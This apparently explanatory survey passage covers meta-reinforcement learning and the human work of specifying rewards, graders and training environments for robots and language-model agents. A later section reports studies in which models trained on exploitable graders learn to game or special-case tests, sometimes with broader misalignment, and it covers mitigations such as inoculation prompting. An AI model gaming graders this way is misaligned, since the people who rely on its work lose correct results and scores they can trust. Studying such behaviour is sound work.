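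PEARL can reuse old experience in training, so it needed about a million steps here, compared with about 100 million for MAESN. But it was also trained with dense rewards, and it did worse than MAML and RL² on Meta-World's held-out tasks.

An agent can search faster than by trying one guess per episode. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) point out in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* that an ideal agent would walk along the semicircle until it found the goal, which could take just one episode.

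A customer could easily judge five episodes. In these experiments, however, a program computed the rewards, and a program that can check whether the agent is within 0.8 of the goal can also return the distance. MAESN's test reward did return the distance inside the goal region. Switching to sparse rewards saves work only when the new task has no program that can measure the distance. For example, a laboratory might have a tracking system that measures every distance, while a customer at home can only say whether a jar is the right one.

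### Training without the dense rewards

Packer and colleagues remove the dense rewards from training as well. Their method, HTR, uses an idea from ordinary RL, where an attempt that misses its goal can still serve as a successful attempt at whatever it did reach:

1. The agent tries a training task with its true, sparse reward, and at first usually earns nothing.
2. For some training batches, the program picks one episode and treats a state the agent reached as the goal of a made-up task.
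3. It recalculates that episode's rewards under the new goal, so that some steps now count as successes.
4. PEARL trains on the batch as if it came from a real task.

All the transitions in the batch have to share one made-up goal, because PEARL is learning to infer a single task from them.

Packer and colleagues tested HTR on three navigation families, each with 100 training goals and 100 test goals. HTR did about as well as PEARL trained with dense rewards. PEARL trained with only sparse rewards learned no reasonable strategy in the same amount of training.

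The made-up goals also change the prior. Early on, the agent only reaches places near its starting point, so the made-up goals are near that point too. The real goals were at a distance of 2.0. When the program relabelled batches with a probability of 0.5 or 0.8, the average distance of the made-up goals leveled off at 0.5. With a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, the average came closer to 2.0. Relabelling too much would train an agent to expect its goal nearby.

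HTR removes the need to write a dense reward formula for each task family, but the formula it replaces, minus the distance to a goal, is about the easiest reward to write. The method is harder to use on tasks whose dense reward takes more work to write. If a robot has to fetch something from a drawer, for example, its early random movements may not achieve anything that resembles a useful goal. Packer and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might then have to define subtasks.

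Wan, Peng and Gangwani (2021), in *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reuse episodes for other existing training tasks instead of inventing new tasks. They choose the task for each episode by estimating how well the agent would do on it after adapting with that episode.

Their example is a square with a goal in each corner. Each task has its own goal, with a large-penalty region near it. One episode hovers over the blue task's penalty region. It would earn −58 under the blue task and −20 under each of the other three, so a method that matches episodes to tasks by their rewards would not use it for the blue task. But the agent can identify the task from the penalty. After adapting with this episode, its estimated score is higher on the blue task (−756) than on the others (−931 to −1,015), before an adjustment for how hard each task is.

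The method did best in five environments with sparse rewards, but made little difference in most environments with dense rewards. It reduces the experience needed for meta-training but not the work of specifying rewards, because it needs the rewards that any episode would have received under every training task. This takes no extra human work if all the tasks share a reward template. If people supplied the labels, relabelling one 200-step episode for 100 tasks would take 20,000 labels. Wan and colleagues also got good results when a learned model estimated the rewards, but that model needs labels to learn from.

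### Learning to give guidance

Meta-training can also supply the dense part of the reward on a new task, so that a person only has to define success. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, train a network $\Phi(s)$ to estimate how much reward an agent can still earn from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible. On a new task, the program adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

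to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then $\Phi$ should be 0.9 two steps from the goal, 0.81 three steps away and 0.729 four steps away. From three steps away, a step toward the goal earns $0.9\times0.9-0.81=0$, and a step away from it earns $0.9\times0.729-0.81\approx-0.15$. The agent finds out immediately that it went the wrong way, without having to reach the goal.

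Adding a term of this form never changes which policy is optimal. If $\Phi$ is wrong because the new task differs from the training tasks, the agent may learn more slowly, but it is still learning the task the user specified. A mistake in a hand-written dense reward can be worse, because it may make the wrong behavior optimal.

Zou and colleagues need a reward for every training task. These rewards can in principle be sparse, but ordinary RL must still be able to make some progress on the tasks with them.

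### No rewards when only the dynamics change

If every task has the same objective, the agent may not need rewards on a new task. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) considers robots whose motors or sensors change after training, and which no longer have the laboratory equipment that measured their reward.

NoRML keeps MAML's inner step but replaces the rewards with a learned function $A_\psi(s,a,s')$, which scores an action from the state before it, the action itself and the state after it:

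$$\theta_i=\theta+\theta_{\text{offset}}+\alpha\sum A_\psi(s,a,s')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The offset is the same for all tasks. It lets the agent explore with one set of weights and start adapting from another. Meta-training then works like this:

1. Run the current policy in several versions of the environment and record the transitions without rewards.
2. Adapt the policy to each version with the formula above.
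3. Run each adapted policy and score it with the true reward.
4. Use these scores to improve $\theta$, the offset and the function $A_\psi$.

On a new task, the robot only needs steps 1 and 2.

In the simplest experiment, a point should move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the environment rotates all its movements by an unknown angle. If the angle is 90 degrees, the action "down" moves the point to the right. The learned function, which replaces the true reward, gives this transition a high score because it ends near the goal, just as the true reward would. The update therefore makes "down" more likely.

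This can't work if the objective changes between tasks. When two tasks have the same dynamics, the same policy produces the same kinds of transitions in both, whatever the rewards are. NoRML would therefore make the same update whether the cheetah should run forward or backward. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states that transitions must be enough to represent the change.

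In another experiment, a wiring error could swap the cheetah's two hip motors. This family had only two tasks, so the agent just had to determine whether the motors were swapped. NoRML adapted reasonably well after a single episode without rewards, while MAML needed at least five episodes with rewards for similar performance. In a pole-balancing task with a sensor error of up to 10 degrees, both methods reached the maximum score, but NoRML learned faster.

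With NoRML, nobody has to specify a reward for the new task, and training needs only one reward formula because the objective never changes. For the maker of the robot cook, this would help with a stiff drawer or a worn motor in a customer's kitchen, but not with a new dish, which changes the objective.

### A prior over what people want

A customer who wants a new dish could demonstrate it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. A common version assumes that a demonstrator chooses a course of action $\tau$ with probability

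$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One demonstration is consistent with many reward functions. Suppose a customer makes tea and puts the milk in first, but doesn't care about the order. If the reward for milk first exceeds the reward for milk last by $D$, the probability of the demonstration is $1/(1+e^{-D})$. This probability keeps rising as $D$ grows, so the best-fitting reward makes putting the milk in last infinitely worse than putting it in first.

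Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit this overfitting by learning a starting point for the reward function from earlier tasks. Their algorithm, MandRIL, applies MAML to a reward network:

1. Draw some training tasks and split each task's demonstrations into two sets.
2. Compute the best policy under the current reward network, and compare how often it visits each state with how often the demonstrator does in the first set.
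3. Take a gradient step that raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy, and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often.
4. Check the adjusted reward against the second set, and use the result to improve the starting weights.

On a new task, the program performs steps 2 and 3 with one or a few demonstrations. In the tea example, one gradient step of size 1 from $D=0$ gives $D=1$, which raises the probability of adding the milk first to only 0.73. Behavior that the demonstration doesn't specify, such as not knocking over the cups, stays close to what was usual in the training tasks.

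The training tasks need no reward functions, but each needs at least two demonstrations because of the split in step 1. For example, giving ten demonstrations for each of 100 dishes, at 15 minutes per demonstration, would take 250 hours. Xu and colleagues describe the demonstrations as coming from an expert policy, which could be a program, but a team that has such a program for every task has usually specified the task in some other way.

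*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) combines this idea with inference like PEARL's. Its method, PEMIRL, infers $z$ from a single demonstration and gives $z$ to both the reward function and the policy. PEMIRL is designed to keep the reward function separate from the dynamics. Such a reward function is more useful than a copied behavior because a robot could retrain with it after its kitchen changed.

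### Choosing the better of two attempts

Some tasks are hard for people to demonstrate, particularly with a robot's arm. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use comparisons instead. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. If a reward network $\hat r$ gives the clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

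$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices. The full method has five steps:

1. Use MAML on comparisons from earlier tasks to find starting weights for the reward network.
2. Let the robot practice the new task with ordinary RL, using the network's output as its reward.
3. At intervals, pick pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward network disagree most, and ask the user to choose.
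4. Reset the network to its starting weights and adapt it to all the choices so far.
5. Recalculate the rewards for stored experience and continue practicing.

The reset matters, because a version that kept updating the same weights did worse.

This method needs far less user feedback than earlier preference methods, but the robot learns its policy by ordinary RL, which takes a lot of practice. Hejna and Sadigh argue that adapting a reward network takes fewer answers from the user than adapting a policy, because fitting a model to labelled examples is easier than RL.

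Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward network on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. PEBBLE, an earlier method without this training, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh's method reached nearly 100% success on almost all six tasks with a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons PEBBLE was given for each. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few. At ten seconds each, 25,000 comparisons would take 69 hours, and 1,250 would take three and a half.

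A program made these choices by adding up Meta-World's hand-written rewards for each clip, so the ten training tasks depended on ten dense reward functions. People are less consistent than a formula, and they get tired. Hejna and Sadigh report that they also trained policies from real users' answers and used the method on a real robot arm.

The training comparisons don't have to come from reward functions. If a team already has a policy for each earlier task, a program can generate comparisons for a task by ranking clips of that task's policy above clips of the other policies. This could reduce the work of specifying training tasks, although someone must already have specified what each policy should do.

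The table compares what each method required. All the numbers of tasks refer to the experiments described above.

| Method | Training tasks | What people specified for training | Feedback on a new task | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESN | 100 per family | One dense formula per family | Sparse rewards | Program |
| PEARL, hidden goal | 100 | One dense formula | Sparse rewards, about five episodes before it adapts | Program |
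| HTR | 100 per family | One sparse formula per family | Sparse rewards | Program |
| NoRML, cheetah | 2 | One reward formula | None | Program, in training only |
| MandRIL | Varies | At least two demonstrations per task | One or a few demonstrations | Expert policy |
| Few-shot preferences | 10 | Ten dense reward functions | A twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons | Program, plus a test with real users |

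### Reward models for individual users

Developers of language models also train reward models on comparisons, often with the same formula. They usually pool the choices of many users, which hides differences between users. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single reward model fitted to the pooled choices will favor short answers for everyone.

Meta-learning would treat each user as a task. Suppose a reward model has learned that some users prefer long answers and others prefer short ones, and that each type chooses its preferred length with probability 0.88. A new user starts with a 40% chance of preferring long answers. If she picks the longer of two answers, this rises to 83%, and after a second such choice it is 97%. Two comparisons are enough because data from earlier users has already established the likely preferences. Nobody has to write a reward function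 for her, but many earlier users had to provide enough comparisons for the model to learn how people differ.

### When the wish lies outside the prior

Now suppose this user wants answers that cite their sources and doesn't care about length. In the first three comparisons, the longer answer happened to be the one with citations. The model now assigns a 99.6% probability to her liking long answers, so it will give her long answers whether or not they cite sources.

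More comparisons may not correct this. If two answers are equally long and only one has citations, both user types are indifferent, so the model predicts a 50% chance that the user will choose either answer. If she chooses the answer with citations ten times in a row, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024 for both types, so the model's belief about her type doesn't change.

Choosing questions by disagreement could make the problem worse. If every copy of the reward network predicts 50% for a pair, there is no disagreement and so no reason to ask about that pair. Real networks would differ somewhat on unfamiliar features, and with enough relevant comparisons they could learn a preference that no earlier user had. The problem is most serious when there are few comparisons, which is when meta-learning is supposed to help most.

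PEARL's way of combining evidence has a related weakness. It multiplies normal distributions, and the product of two is always narrower than either one. If one transition gives a distribution centered on $z=-1$ and another gives one centered on $z=1$, each with a variance of 1, the combined belief is centered on 0 with a variance of 0.5. The agent becomes more confident in a value that neither transition supports. The network could learn to give unfamiliar transitions a very large variance, but training on familiar tasks doesn't teach it to.

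MAESN has a partial safeguard, because it can keep taking gradient steps when its first attempts fail. However, the version that worked best in the experiments adapts only $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so it is limited to behaviors that different values of $z$ already produce.

The experiments with these methods mostly drew new tasks from the same family as the training tasks, and the six Meta-World tasks in the preference study had much in common with the other ten. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often the methods would make confident but wrong inferences in practice.

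The kind of feedback determines how easily someone would notice that an agent has misunderstood the task. With sparse rewards, the agent keeps failing to earn any. With demonstrations or comparisons, it can score well on the reward it inferred while doing the wrong thing, so a person has to check the result separately. This need not take long. If an agent with the wrong goal satisfies the user only one time in five, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of three attempts will reveal the mistake.

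## Language-model agents trained across many graded environments

Meta-World's developers wrote 50 rewards for one simulated robot arm. Companies that train language models to act as agents need many more scored tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, finding the cheapest listing on a copy of a rental site, or building a table in a spreadsheet. A language model can read its goal in the instructions, so rewards don't have to convey it. But something still has to score each attempt during training, and a person has to write that scorer or at least check it.

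### When training on many tasks is meta-RL

Training one model on many tasks is meta-RL when part of the task is hidden, the model's context (the text it can currently read) contains a record of earlier attempts, and the outer loop rewards the model for using that record. The context then plays the same role as the hidden state in RL². If the instructions describe the whole task and the model gets a single attempt without feedback, the model has nothing to learn about the task by trying it, and this is multi-task training rather than meta-RL.

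The boundary between ordinary RL and meta-RL isn't sharp. Ordinary RL already rewards a coding agent for adapting within an episode, as when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different fix. Training over several episodes, as in RL², also rewards a failed attempt that reveals something useful in later episodes.

### Three attempts at one task

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced a method of this kind called LaMer:

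1. The model attempts a task.
2. If it fails, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The task restarts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context.
4. The trial ends after a success or a third failure.
5. An ordinary RL algorithm updates the weights, using rewards from the current attempt and from later ones.

For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return in step 5 is

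$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between attempts, normally 0.6. If the model fails twice and then earns a reward of 1, its first attempt gets a credit of $0.6^2=0.36$. Ordinary RL would give it nothing.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose a cautious first attempt succeeds 40% of the time and, if it fails, the second attempt has a 50% chance of success. An exploratory first attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, but if it fails, the second has a 90% chance. Over two attempts with $\gamma=0.6$, the expected return is 0.68 for exploration and 0.58 for caution. With $\gamma=0.2$, caution has the higher expected return, 0.46 compared with 0.43.

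Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, separately on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated web shop. They compared LaMer with four ordinary RL algorithms. Each method used the same number of episodes per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts.

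| Environment | Best ordinary RL, one attempt | Best ordinary RL, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and the web shop, LaMer does worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt but much better by the third. Ordinary RL is therefore the better choice on these tasks when the agent gets only one attempt.

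Some of the improvement comes from the written reflections. Without them, when the context contained only the record of earlier attempts, LaMer solved 34.8% of the Sokoban tasks, fewer than the best ordinary RL method did. It stayed well ahead on the other two environments.

The researchers also trained on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulator and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL. On tasks with two objects to put away, LaMer succeeded on 50.2% and ordinary RL on 36.0%. The training tasks included heating an object and putting it somewhere, so the held-out tasks were new combinations of mostly familiar steps.

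### The same games with and without retries

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its method, ORBIT, has no separate reflection step. The model plays each game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward is the number of games it wins. Training used rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The ordinary RL baseline trained on the same five games with the same test for success, but one episode at a time.

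Neither model was trained on the two test games. One game is to find the way through an unknown maze, and the other is Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence. The table shows the success rate on the third attempt for Qwen3-8B.

| Test game | No further training | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

In the maze, ordinary RL achieves most of the improvement. On Mastermind, it makes the model worse, even though Wordle also involves guessing a hidden sequence from feedback. ORBIT and ordinary RL use the same games and rewards, so the gap between them must come mainly from training over several attempts. However, two test games and three attempts are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *MAGE* (2026) applies meta-RL to language agents that must adapt to different opponents.

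ORBIT needed no more hand-written reward functions than its baseline. Lin and colleagues ignored the games' own step-by-step rewards and scored only success. One reason was that games with larger rewards would have dominated training, as some tasks did under Meta-World's old rewards. Five success tests, one per game, covered 2,560 training tasks, with 512 versions of each game.

On a new task, a person might only have to tell the agent whether each attempt succeeded. But the task also has to be repeatable. An agent can restart a maze, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

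### A dense reward from an answer checker

Meta-RL can also provide guidance within a single attempt. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, treat each mathematics problem as a task and each block of the model's written reasoning as an episode. Their method, MRT, rewards a block for making a correct answer more likely:

1. The model starts reasoning about a problem, and the program stops it after a random number of blocks.
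2. From that point, the program samples several continuations. In half of them the model has to answer immediately, and in the other half it can keep reasoning.
3. An answer checker gives each final answer a 1 or a 0.
4. RL rewards correct answers and adds a bonus for progress.

If $J$ is the probability of a correct answer when the model has to answer immediately, the progress bonus for a block is

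$$r_{\text{progress}}=J(\text{after the block})-J(\text{before the block}).$$

For example, a block that raises this probability from 20% to 50% receives a reward of 0.3, and one that lowers it receives a negative reward. The formula has the same form as the shaping reward of Zou and colleagues, with the probability of a correct answer as $\Phi$ and no discount.

The program derives this dense reward from the answer checker with extra computation, so nobody has to write it, but the gains in accuracy were small. One model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 54.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training, 55.0% after ordinary RL on 919 competition problems, and 55.9% after MRT on the same problems. A second model of the same size went from 44.9% to 46.0% with ordinary RL and to 47.1% with MRT. MRT's advantage over ordinary RL was only about one percentage point for each model, although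 Qu and colleagues emphasize that its gain was two to three times as large.

MRT is meta-RL in a looser sense than LaMer or ORBIT. The model gets no outside feedback between blocks, so it can only notice a mistake by checking its own work.

### What scores the attempts

Companies usually call the program that scores an attempt a grader. In a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, and an environment as the actions available to the model and the setting they affect. A grader is therefore an authored reward function under another name. How much work it takes depends on its type:

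- An answer checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer. One program can check thousands of problems, but each needs a correct reference.
- Unit tests run the model's code and check what it does. Each coding task usually needs its own tests.
- A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and another language model judges whether the answer meets the criteria. This works for reports or advice, which a simple program can't score.

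A judge model can have unintended biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models against judges biased toward certain wording or self-praising answers. After a certain point in training, the biased judge's score kept rising while a score without the bias fell or leveled off. Some of the affected models did almost as well as before on a general benchmark, possibly because the model that scored it had similar biases. A second judge model may therefore not reveal the first one's biases.

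As in XLand, the model learns little from tasks that are too hard or too easy, even with a correct grader. GRPO, the algorithm ORBIT uses, scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25. If all succeed or all fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2.5%, a group of four attempts contains a success about 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for a group of 64.

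A task that no model solves may also be impossible. To rule this out, one environment developer would have a second person solve the task without seeing the solution, which adds human work.

### What environments cost

Most of the available price figures come from unnamed people. Barber and Denain got input from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive ones cost about four to five times as much as others. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a website copy at around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack.

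Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. These discussions are not evidence of what Anthropic spent.

A good template can save a lot of money. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying 2,560 separate tasks, the number ORBIT used, would cost about $0.5 million to $5 million. ORBIT instead sampled its tasks from five games. But businesses want agents that can fix their software or update customer records, and Wordle puzzles are poor practice for that work.

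Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a fixed budget can pay for a few carefully made tasks or many generated ones with weaker reward signals and less variety. It predicts that laboratories will increasingly pay for quality. Mechanize would benefit if they did, but its estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task gives the argument some support. If that is right, a $200 task with a faulty grader wastes far more than its purchase price.

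The interviewees said the most important quality of a grader is that a model can't get a high score without doing the task. Making such a grader takes many rounds of testing and correction, and coordinating the people who do this work is a major obstacle to producing more tasks.

### How often graders are wrong

OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding evaluation set, are broken. The audit gives an idea of how common faulty graders can be, but it does not measure errors in training rewards.

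An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also be broken.

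The auditors found four main problems. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions don't mention. Some instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and others point the model toward the wrong behavior. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers judged this last problem to be the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

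All of these make an evaluation score misleading. In training, a test that is too strict would leave good work unrewarded, while one that checks too little would reward bad work and so encourage more of it.

Developers of real software projects wrote the tests to check particular changes. Reusing the tests avoids writing thousands of graders, but engineers still have to check them. Five reviews of each of the 286 tasks make 1,430 reviews. If each review took half an hour, a figure assumed only for illustration, the reviews would take experienced engineers 715 hours.

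Expert attention doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark either. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that recommendation after the audit.

### When a flawed reward affects other tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted. Two studies from 2025 suggest that its effects can spread beyond the task with the faulty grader. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November, linked reward hacking learned in coding environments to misaligned behavior elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* reported a similar effect after training on harmless tasks where shortcuts could earn a high score, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases.

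In later experiments, the hacking itself consistently spread, but results differed on how much other behavior worsened. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on coding environments with exploitable graders. They then tested it on held-out coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by gaming the tests or special-casing them. The hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on another set and on tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*.

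The model also took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate test, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. The study covers only one fairly small model, and every environment in the hacking experiment was exploitable.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found a similar pattern in two larger models. Hacking carried over to held-out environments with a different structure, but again without severe misalignment. By contrast, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found strong and broad misalignment in models that had learned to hack, even though the models had first trained on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The experiments differed in their models and training, so it isn't clear why the results differed.

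Adding well-designed rewards doesn't necessarily make up for bad ones. Khursheed and colleagues also tested versions of their model that they had first trained to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. During the coding training, they devoted about a quarter of each step to questions about these rules and rewarded answers that followed them. The models hacked the held-out coding tasks as much as they did without these questions.

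### Limiting the damage

Inoculation prompting is one way to limit the spread. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, and they remove the instruction afterward. This makes the model less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. In Jose and Stastny's RL experiments, it prevented the broad misalignment.

*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) reports that an instruction tends to work better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behavior before training. Developers can check how strongly it does so without a full training run. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) found that some unwanted behavior could still appear without the instruction. It tested only training on example answers, not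 RL.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with two ways of penalizing detected hacks, in a coding environment and a medical conversation environment. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the flaw in the reward. But penalizing hacks requires a detector, another grader that someone has to build and check. Inoculation takes only a short instruction, but it leaves the faulty grader in place, so the model still isn't learning to do the task properly.

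None of these reward-hacking studies tested MAML or RL², and the experiments with ORBIT and LaMer did not measure whether training over several attempts makes hacking more or less likely. An agent that learns from failed attempts might find a grader's faults sooner, since each attempt gives it more information about what earns a reward. The studies also did not establish how many faulty graders it takes to change behavior elsewhere. Every training environment in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment was exploitable, so the effect of one faulty grader in a hundred is unknown.

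## How many training tasks are needed and when the effort is repaid

Training environments for language-model agents can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task, so it matters how many tasks an agent needs. Researchers have proved bounds on the number of sampled tasks needed, but creating those tasks may take almost no human work or a great deal. Let $n$ be the number of sampled training tasks and $N$ the number of written reward functions.

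### Learning a bias from many tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) analyzes supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and doesn't have to explore. Bias here means anything that narrows the possible solutions before the learner sees data from a new task, so it serves as the prior. Baxter represents a bias as a set of functions the learner may choose from. A person supplies a family of these sets, and the learner looks for one that contains good solutions to most tasks.

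A simplified version shows where the number of tasks comes from. Suppose there are $K$ candidate sets, and we know the smallest loss, between 0 and 1, that each set allows on each training task. Averaging over $n$ independently drawn tasks gives an estimate of how well a set suits the whole task distribution. For one set, the probability that this estimate is too low by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $K$ sets, the probability that any estimate is that far off is at most $K$ times as large, and it stays below $\delta$ if

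$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 sets, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 496 tasks. With a million sets it gives only 841, because the number of tasks grows logarithmically with the number of sets.

A real learner has to estimate each loss from a limited number of examples, and the family may contain infinitely many sets. Baxter's theorem covers this case. It requires

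$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\;\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

and enough examples of each task. The capacity $C$ is roughly the number of sets in the family, counting sets that perform almost equally well as one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss that a set allows on new tasks is then at most $\varepsilon$ above its training loss, whichever set the learner picks. The theorem assumes that losses are bounded and that training tasks and new tasks come independently from the same distribution.

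For the 1,000 sets above, the theorem gives about 307,000 tasks instead of 496. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they are sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

Baxter also applied the theorem to a neural network with $W$ weights that computes $k$ features shared by all tasks. Each task adds only a small output layer. If we keep the accuracy fixed and ignore constants, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to $W$, and the number of examples per task in proportion to

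$$k+1+\frac{W}{n}.$$

With $k=10$ and $W=10{,}000$, this expression is 10,011 labels for a single task but 12 labels per task for 10,000 tasks. Once the network has learned the features, a new task needs about 11. The learner therefore needs far fewer labels per task, but only if it trains on thousands of tasks. This is worthwhile if a program samples the tasks, but not if a person has to write a reward for each one.

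The guarantee covers only the average over tasks. If the training loss and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, the average loss on new tasks is at most 0.1, but up to a fifth of those tasks could still have a loss of 0.5 or more.

### Agents that have to explore

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies the problem for RL. The learner has simulators for $n$ tasks drawn independently from the task distribution and can practice in them without limit. Its regret, $\mathcal{R}_T$, is the difference in average cost (negative reward) over $T$ steps between its policy and the Bayes-optimal policy on new tasks from the same distribution.

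If states, actions and costs are all finite in number, so is the set $\Pi$ of possible policies. For the policy that does best on the training tasks,

$$\mathcal{R}_T\le C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step.

The formula requires many training tasks because $\Pi$ is large. A policy with memory needs an action for every possible history. With 10 states, 5 actions and 2 possible costs, each step has 100 possibilities, so there are about $10^{20}$ histories of ten steps. To guarantee a regret of at most a tenth of the maximum cost, the formula requires more than $10^{22}$ training tasks.

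Tamar and colleagues also proved that exponential growth with $T$ is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, each task has its own binary code of $T$ digits, and the states an agent passes through almost always spell out this code. Only the last action is scored, and the right action depends on the code, so an agent that has never seen a code cannot know the right action for it. With 20 digits there are about a million codes, and if all are equally likely, a million random draws still miss about 37% of them.

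This example is so hard because knowing the right action for one code gives no information about the others. Most real tasks have more in common. Tamar and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the policy from putting too much probability on one action. The penalty makes the result less sensitive to any single training task, and it improves the bound if no two tasks produce completely different histories under the same policy. If the distribution contains a finite number of tasks, their bound no longer grows exponentially with $T$, but it gets worse as the rarest task becomes less likely.

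### Dimension and structure

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) estimate the task distribution from the training tasks, then look for the best policy for that estimate. They describe each task by a vector of $d$ numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal. To make the estimate, they place a small bell curve around each training task and average the curves, so nearby tasks also get some probability.

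With probability at least $1-1/n$, the regret satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_T\le 2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}.$$

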